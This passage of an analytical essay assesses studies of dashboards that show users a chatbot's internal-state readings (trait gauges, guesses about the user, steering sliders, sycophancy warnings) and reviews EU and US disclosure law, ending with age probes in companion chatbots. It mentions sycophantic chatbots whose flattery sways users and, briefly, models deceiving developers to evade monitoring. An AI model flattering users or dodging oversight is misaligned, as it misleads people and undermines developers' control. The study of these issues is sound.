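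Those who saw the chart liked it, rating it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. But they hardly used it to change anything. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and their finished chatbots had similar traits. They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Nobody asked them to predict the traits again after seeing the chart, so the study can't show whether their predictions would have improved.

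The chart group reported more trust in the chatbot at the end, averaging 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 in the other group. The difference between the averages was 0.46 times the typical spread of individual scores, a measure called Cohen's d. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the chart group would have about a 63% chance of reporting more trust than a random person from the other group.

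If a chart made people trust a chatbot more regardless of what the chart showed, it would also make them trust a sycophantic chatbot more. Someone in distress might then follow that chatbot's flattering advice because the chart made the chatbot look well tested. An average increase in trust, with no change in what people did, is not evidence that they had learned to tell good chatbots from bad ones.

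Karny and colleagues interpret the result more favourably, suggesting that people trusted the system because they could see evidence of how their prompt affected it, and that this supports informed consent even without giving people control. One participant's experience fits this view. The chart indicated that the chatbot was giving honesty little weight, although the prompt had asked for honesty, and the chatbot then stated something false. But the gauges for honesty and hallucination were among the least reliable on the chart, so the match may have been luck.

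The evidence for the rise in trust is also thin. The chart group had reported slightly more trust before seeing the chart, and the increase from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). The final difference in trust was the only significant result among seven such comparisons in the questionnaire. If the chart had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about 30% of the time.

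A fairer test would include a third group that sees a fake chart, with readings from somebody else's chatbot. If the fake chart raised trust as much as the real one, the trust would be coming from how the display looks. Companies should run this test before citing users' enthusiasm as a reason to adopt such a display, since people can like a chart that doesn't help them.

### A chart that follows the conversation

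In the 2026 study, Karny and colleagues gave 246 participants chatbots to use instead of asking them to design one. Some started with an obedient assistant and others with a bold character willing to play any role. Everyone read the chatbot's system prompt, rated six traits, chatted for ten minutes, and rated the traits again. They then repeated these steps with the other chatbot.

Nobody saw any readings in the first session. In the second, 81 people again saw only a list of traits, 85 saw a sunburst chart based on the system prompt, and 80 saw a sunburst chart that changed after every message. The last group also had a panel that traced one trait through the conversation. After each message, the panel switched to the trait that had changed most, and a notice such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" appeared in the chat.

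To measure calibration error, the researchers compared each person's final ratings with the average readings from their conversation:

error = √[(1/6) × Σ(rating − reading)²]

Both numbers run from −1 to 1, and Σ adds up the squared differences for the six traits. Someone who was off by 0.6 on three traits and exactly right on the other three would have an error of √(3 × 0.36/6), or about 0.42.

Without a display, people estimated the internal states poorly, and chatting did not make their estimates more accurate. Measured against the starting readings, their average error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-play character.

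Displays modestly reduced the error in the second session (d = −0.36), and the updated chart did modestly better than the fixed one (d = −0.32). On the same bell-curve assumption, a random person with a display would have about a 60% chance of a smaller error than one without. The benefit came mostly in conversations with the role-play character, whose traits were harder to judge.

The results on trust differed from those in 2025. People without a display became more trusting over the study and more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, while those with a display did not. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays tempered overconfidence. They may be right, but the paper reports the change within each group, and a rise in one group without a clear rise in another does not prove that the groups differ. Together, the two studies do not reliably show whether such charts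 raise or lower trust.

The study has other limits. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and they used one small model. They also tested ten-minute conversations, although they worry most about relationships with chatbots that last for months.

### Did people learn about the chatbot or about the gauge?

A more basic problem with the 2026 result is that the researchers measured error against the same readings that the display showed. Only people with a chart had therefore seen some or all of the right answers.

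Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply copy the chart, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the chart showed one moment at a time. The results give this some support. If people with the updated chart had copied its final readings, their ratings should have matched those readings especially well, but they were not significantly closer than the ratings of people with the fixed chart.

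The reply shows that people had to combine what they saw, but they may only have combined the display's readings. People who see a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too low will estimate its average reading better than people who have never seen it, but they will know less about the actual temperature. People could also have learned from the display what its numbers usually look like. For example, someone who finds a chatbot very warm and would rate its empathy at 0.9 might see the gauge stay near 0.3 throughout a warm conversation. If they then write 0.3, their error disappears even though their opinion of the chatbot hasn't changed.

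One participant, P224, looked at the gauge but decided to rely on the role-play character's replies instead. P224 asked the character for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, +1. The gauge was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Even if P224 had rated the other five traits with perfect accuracy, the empathy rating alone would have produced an overall error of 0.56.

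Karny and colleagues treat P224 as a case of poor calibration caused by ignoring the display, but they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive on the surface. If empathy means responding kindly to someone's situation, P224 had direct evidence of it in the replies, while the gauge showed only a number calculated before each reply began.

Another possible explanation is that the gauge scores practical advice as unempathetic even when it is kind, because the prompts used to build its unempathetic end called for detachment and a focus on facts. The paper's other cases fit this pattern. One person's empathy reading fell from slightly positive to −0.65 after a question about a retirement account. Another's averaged −0.46 over nine questions ranging from national politics to retirement savings. The gauge's zero point may also be in the wrong place, which would make a fairly neutral chatbot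 look cold.

Yet the gauge was probably measuring something real. P146, who had asked the retirement question, saw only the fixed chart, which showed mild empathy of +0.08. P146 called the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The live readings, which P146 never saw, averaged −0.51 after the change of topic. Because P146 relied on the text, this agreement is much better evidence for the gauge than agreement from someone who had been watching it.

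The label P224 saw was probably wrong, or at least misleading. A gauge that read "focused on practical advice" would have fitted both conversations, and P224 would have had no reason to reject it. The model may have been disposed to be cold while its text concealed this, as Karny and colleagues suggest, but one conversation can't establish that. People who had not seen the gauge would have to read and rate the replies.

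Such ratings would settle much of the argument. Researchers could collect them for every conversation and check whether people who saw a gauge made judgments closer to the ratings than people who didn't. They could also ask users to predict how the chatbot will respond in new situations, such as whether it will correct a false claim in the next message. If people who have seen the gauge predict better, they have learned something about the chatbot. So far, the 2026 study shows that people can read and remember a gauge, but not that reading it helps them understand the system.

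### When to show a reading, and how many

A chart that isn't updated after the conversation starts soon goes out of date. P146 noticed this problem, but P234, who also had a fixed chart, did not. P234 reported using the chart "to guide ratings" and rated the chatbot as mildly sycophantic at the end, almost the same as before the chat, although the live reading had been far towards the honest end on 10 of the 13 turns. A company that can't update a display should remove it once the conversation starts or label it clearly as a forecast.

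Participants also found the updated chart less clear than the fixed one, by 0.60 to 1.15 points on a scale from −3 to 3. In the TalkTuner study, three people noticed that the model's guesses changed often and seemed to lose information they had given at the start. Smoothing the display would hide such changes, but if the model really has lost information such as the user's age, the user needs to know.

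TalkTuner displayed four attributes, the 2025 chart displayed eight pairs of traits, and the 2026 chart displayed six. Karny and colleagues chose six to avoid overwhelming people, but nobody has compared displays with different numbers of traits. TalkTuner's users asked for more detail, including non-binary gender and ethnicity, but people who agreed to spend an hour testing a dashboard may want more on it than people who open a chatbot to get a recipe.

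*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that shows users only one to three readings of a model's internal state, chosen afresh for each request. The tool has a model produce several drafts, finds the directions in which the drafts' activations differ most, and has another model name them. Each direction becomes a slider for a quality such as warmth. In a test with 16 people, using the sliders took less mental effort and caused less frustration than typing instructions. Fifteen of the 16 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes themselves.

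The test suggests choosing readings by their relevance to the task, though it does not show that fewer sliders are better, because everyone had the same kind of display. A chatbot dashboard could stay nearly empty and show a guess about the user only when that guess would noticeably change the answer. In the Maldives conversation, the dashboard would have shown its guess about the user's income and could have left out his age.

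### Alerts and controls

The 2026 display flagged the largest change after every message, even when no change was large. It compared each reading only with the previous one. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that this misses slow drift, and suggest describing how a trait has changed over the whole conversation. They tested the alerts, the updated chart and the history panel only as a package, so nobody knows which of them helped.

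*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents a more forceful alert, a prototype that flags manipulation in a chatbot's replies. A notice interrupts the conversation, names the type of pressure, explains in a sentence how it works, and gives the number of earlier replies with the same problem. Users can then see the suspect words highlighted and read what hidden incentive may lie behind them. This is much more useful than a moving needle because it gives users something to check.

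But people can believe a warning and still be influenced by what it warns about. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as justified. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. One banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." Another added that this could harm relationships and well-being.

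Both warnings lowered trust slightly. The first warning's effect on trust in the chatbot's moral qualities was d = −0.18. But neither warning reliably made people less convinced that they had been right, or more willing to apologize and repair the relationship. A small benefit remains possible, since the estimates for how right people felt were compatible with effects of up to about 0.2.

Everyone saw the same banner, which was not based on any reading of the model's internal state. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not see a general warning as applying to them. A live alert about a particular reply might work better, but nobody has tested this. The finding also exposes a weakness in all three display studies, which measured what people thought of the chatbot. A sycophancy gauge could make people's ratings of the chatbot more accurate and still leave them just as flattered. Researchers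 should test whether such a gauge changes users' minds about their own conduct, and a company that sees the reading rise should also try to make the model less sycophantic.

Controls let users act on the internal states they are shown. Five TalkTuner users said, without being asked, that they preferred the buttons to writing detailed prompts. But users may misunderstand what a control does. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) reports interviews with eight experts who used steering to correct an image model's mistakes. All of them succeeded, and they began to base their trust on how the model responded instead of on whether an explanation sounded plausible. Yet only one understood the control's scale, on which −1 removed a feature and +1 doubled it, and several mistakenly thought they were changing the model's weights.

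If experts can use a control without understanding it, other people can too, as long as they can see what it does. Mallavarapu and Gu show sample text for each end of a slider, highlight what changed in the draft, and offer a reset button. TalkTuner would benefit from the same features. With them, the man planning his trip to the Maldives would have seen "10 days" crossed out and "8 days" beside it, and could have restored the two days.

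## What the law requires and how a disclosure duty could be written

Weaver notes that TalkTuner has raised the question of whether AI developers should have to be more transparent. None of the rules in this table requires a company to show users readings from a chatbot's activations. EU data protection law comes closest, because a company's recorded guess about a user may count as her personal data.

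| Rule | Who must inform whom | Applies from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies tell people that they face an AI, and mark what it generates | August 2026 | Outputs |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Makers of high-risk systems inform the organisations that use them | December 2027 or August 2028 | How to interpret outputs |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations explain certain decisions to the people affected | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice | The logic of a decision |
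| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | Organisations give people their personal data, and explain fully automated decisions | May 2018 | The logic of a decision, and perhaps recorded readings |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | January 2026 in California, January 2027 in the others | The company's procedures |

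### Labels, instructions and explanations under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current wording of the best-known transparency rules in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark the text, images, sound and video their systems generate in a way that software can detect. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave companies until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market.

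The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt intermediate steps, such as a model's chain of thought, from marking. Single words and interface labels are also exempt. A gauge that shows "teenager" would therefore need no mark, but a paragraph describing an activation probably would if users could read it. These rules cover how companies label what they show and do not require them to show more.

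One part of Article 50 covers AI systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to infer people's emotions or sort them by traits such as age or gender. A company that uses such a system must tell people that it is running, but need not tell them what it concluded. A voice assistant built to estimate callers' ages from their voices would generally need this notice, while a text chatbot that guesses a user's age from their words would not, even though the user might find both guesses equally intrusive.

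Article 13 covers high-risk systems, which include AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. Makers must build these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy. An employer would get this information, but a job applicant would not. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

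The job applicant can use Article 86. If an organisation relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision that significantly harms someone's interests, that person can usually demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, though not Article 86, so people will probably struggle to use this right before December 2027. Even then, an employer could explain without looking at any activations that the system ranked an applicant low because of a gap in her work history. An everyday chatbot falls outside both articles unless somebody uses it for one of the listed purposes.

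### What counts as an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes an important decision about them by purely automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this involves. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

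The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because people could not easily understand either. But the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

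By the same reasoning, a lender that let a language model reject applicants could not meet its duty by handing over thousands of activations. It also could not safely rely on the model's written reasoning, which may leave out what determined the answer. It would do better to rerun the application with a higher income or a different address and report what changed. This test does not require access to the activations.

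Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. The Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot decide this itself. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access when access would compromise a trade secret. An AI company therefore could not refuse an explanation just by calling its probes a trade secret.

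But this right to an explanation covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. If a chatbot recommends a cheaper hotel because it classifies the user as poor, that recommendation is unlikely to qualify.

### Whether a guess about a user is her personal data

The GDPR also lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them and correct mistakes in it, whether or not anyone has made a decision about them. Suppose a chatbot's activations indicate that its user is a man with a low income, when she is a woman with a high one. Can she demand to see this guess and correct it?

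There is a good case that she can. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court added that if the company had withheld the credit profile it actually used, the customer could obtain it through her right of access. It also noted that data a company generates itself can be personal data. A chatbot's provider usually knows whose account it is answering. The guess is about her even if it is wrong, and it may affect the answers she gets.

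The case against is that the provider has no entry reading "male", only activations, and would need a probe to get a guess out of them. If everything a probe could extract counted as personal data, a privacy law would, oddly, require companies to make countless new guesses about their users, including about their health, just to answer requests. The GDPR's recitals also advise organisations not to keep data only to answer possible requests, so there may be nothing left to show by the time she asks.

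A provider could also cite *YS and Others* (2014), where the Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not itself personal data, partly because the applicant could not check its accuracy and have it corrected. A model's computation arguably resembles such an analysis. But a user can check a guess about her own gender better than anyone else can, so the Court's reasoning about accuracy supports her.

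A disclosure duty seems most defensible if it covers probe results but not raw activations. Once a provider has run a probe and stored the result or acted on it, the result looks much like a credit score, and the user should be able to see it. Raw activations are much harder to bring under the right of access. The drawback is that this rewards companies for not running probes, since a provider without them would have nothing to disclose, even if its model gave women and men different advice.

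Correcting a model's guess is harder than seeing it. In *Nowak*, the Court held that the accuracy of data depends on its purpose, so a candidate cannot use the right of correction to change wrong exam answers. A log entry reading "model inferred: male" may likewise be an accurate record of a false guess. The user could reasonably ask the provider to stop using the guess, or to record her real gender beside it, but then she would have to disclose her gender, which she may have preferred to keep private. Steering the model, as TalkTuner does, can change its answers in ways she doesn't want.

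California's consumer privacy law is more explicit about inferences. It treats those that a business draws to build a profile of a consumer as personal information. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose such inferences on request, even those generated internally. A stored guess about a user's income would fit this description well, but an activation that nobody has read raises the same difficulty as in Europe.

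### State laws on frontier developers

Newer U.S. state laws cover the developers of the most capable models and are mainly about catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and limit such risks. They must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

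A company may mention in its framework that it uses probes, but the framework contains nothing about an individual user's conversation. Incident reports are slightly more relevant to internal states, because California's definition of a critical safety incident includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A probe might help the developer discover such a case, which the developer would then report to the state, not to users.

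### Choices in a disclosure duty

In *The Glass Box Paradox*, Farahany (2025), a law professor at Duke University, suggests judging transparency by what people can do with it. She describes five levels. People may learn only that a company used AI, get a rough explanation, test how a change in their circumstances would affect the result, dispute the result before a human reviewer, or see their dispute improve the system for everyone. She argues that real transparency requires at least the ability to dispute a result. The notice under Article 50 tells people only that they are interacting with an AI. A gauge would add a rough explanation, and TalkTuner's controls let users test the effect of a change, but neither lets them dispute a result before a human reviewer.

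Vague wording would weaken a disclosure duty. The OECD's AI principle *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* calls for plain information on the factors and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". That qualifier is reasonable in a principle but risky in a statute. Farahany describes H.R. 7532, a bill in the US Congress that would have required federal agencies to make their AI sufficiently explainable "to the extent practicable". She warns that such laws can lead agencies to produce piles of documents that comply with the rules but help nobody.

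A general duty to disclose "internal states" would be unworkable, because anyone can define a new probe and no list would be complete. A duty limited to the readings a company already takes would encourage it to take none. Legislators could name a few attributes, such as age, gender and income, and require providers to test whether their chatbots give materially different answers when one of them changes. If the answers differ materially, the provider would have to offer users a reading of that attribute. The duty should exclude traits such as sycophancy for now, because the researchers who built gauges for these traits have not compared the readings with people's ratings of the chatbot's replies.

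The duty must also fall on a company that can carry it out. Under the AI Act, a company that markets a chatbot under its own name can be its provider even if another company runs the model. If the provider receives only text through an API, it cannot read the model's internal states. The European Commission lets providers rely on marking tools from the model's supplier, and a disclosure law could similarly require the supplier to send readings of those states. The supplier should send only the readings a user has asked for, and the law should forbid both companies to use them for advertising.

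The European Commission already lists situations in which a single notice that the user is talking to an AI is probably not enough. These include conversations with children or elderly people, advice on money, law or health, and companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Legislators could apply the duty to these situations first, since a wrong assumption about the user is likely to do more harm there than in a request for a recipe.

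They would also have to choose between a live display and one that users open themselves. A live display reaches people who would never think to ask, but the Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see constantly. Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to answer a written request, by which time a reading from the conversation is of little use. A button in the chat could show the reading immediately, and the software could add an automatic notice whenever a guess about the user switches a feature on or off.

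Before offering a reading, the provider should have to show how often it is right about real users and whether changing the internal state it measures changes the model's reply. The provider should publish the rates of false alarms and missed cases for every group the reading can show, and repeat the tests after each update to the model. If a reading fails these tests, the provider should tell users that it has no reliable reading. It would still have to report to the regulator the differences in the model's answers, so it would gain little by building a poor probe.

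The users' right could then read, "If a user asks during a conversation, the provider shall tell them which age group, gender and income level the system appears to have assigned them, how often such readings are wrong, and how to dispute a reading."

Auditors should also see the probes themselves, the test data, and any readings the company withholds from users because attackers could exploit them. The EU already has some of the necessary powers. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and can appoint independent auditors. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The regulation does not mention activations, though access to a system could well include them. But the AI Office may use the information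 it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so legislators would have to write the new duty into that act or create separate powers.

### A companion chatbot that takes its user for a minor

Suppose a companion chatbot for adults allows romantic role play, and a probe indicates that one user is probably under 18. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the company would have to tell her that she is talking to an AI. The European Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for children and for companion chatbots, and notices for children must be easy for them to understand. But Article 50 does not require the company to tell her that the system has classified her as a minor.

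California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, ties duties to what the company knows. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A company with a probe reading that puts the chance of a user being a minor at 80% may not know the user's age, but it can hardly claim that it had no idea. A company that never runs a probe avoids having this evidence. If legislators want companies to protect children on the basis of such readings, they will have to require companies to take them.

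The readings will often be wrong. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 users are minors, and that the probe flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It would flag 4,500 minors and 4,750 adults, so more than half of the flagged users would be adults. If the company closed all these accounts, thousands of adults would lose a companion, and some of them may be strongly attached to it. If it ignored the flags, 4,500 minors could continue the romantic role play.

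A milder response would suit such an uncertain reading. The company could switch off romantic role play at once and show a message: "This app is treating you as under 18, so romantic role play is off. If this is wrong, you can ask for a review." The message leaves out the percentage because a 15-year-old who could watch the score would soon learn how to write like an adult. For the same reason, the app should not show a live age gauge, though one might be harmless in a chatbot that helps people choose clothes.

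A user's word should usually be enough to correct a guess about them. But a teenager who wants the feature back has an obvious reason to lie, so the company needs some evidence. Adults might have to show an identity document to regain a feature they lost because a probe misjudged their age. The chatbot company would learn less about them if an outside service checked their age and returned only "over 18". If that service estimated their age from a photo, Article 50 would generally require a notice, although it did not require one for the chatbot's original guess from their messages.

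It is debatable whether switching off a feature affects an adult significantly enough to count as an automated decision under the GDPR. If it does, she can demand a human review and an explanation of the kind the Court of Justice described. The company would have to find out which of her messages had changed the reading. If they were about homework, she might explain that she is a teacher. But the company's explanation would also show a teenager what to avoid mentioning, so the company may want to give the details only to the reviewer or the authority.

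Complaints will also mislead the company about the probe's mistakes. Adults misclassified as children will complain, but hardly any 14-year-old will report being classified as an adult. The company might conclude that the probe flags too many adults and raise the threshold, which would make the probe miss more children. To find out how many it misses, someone has to test it on users whose ages are known, including minors who take part with their parents' consent. An auditor should see those results and also check whether the chatbot stops the romantic role play after the probe flags a user.
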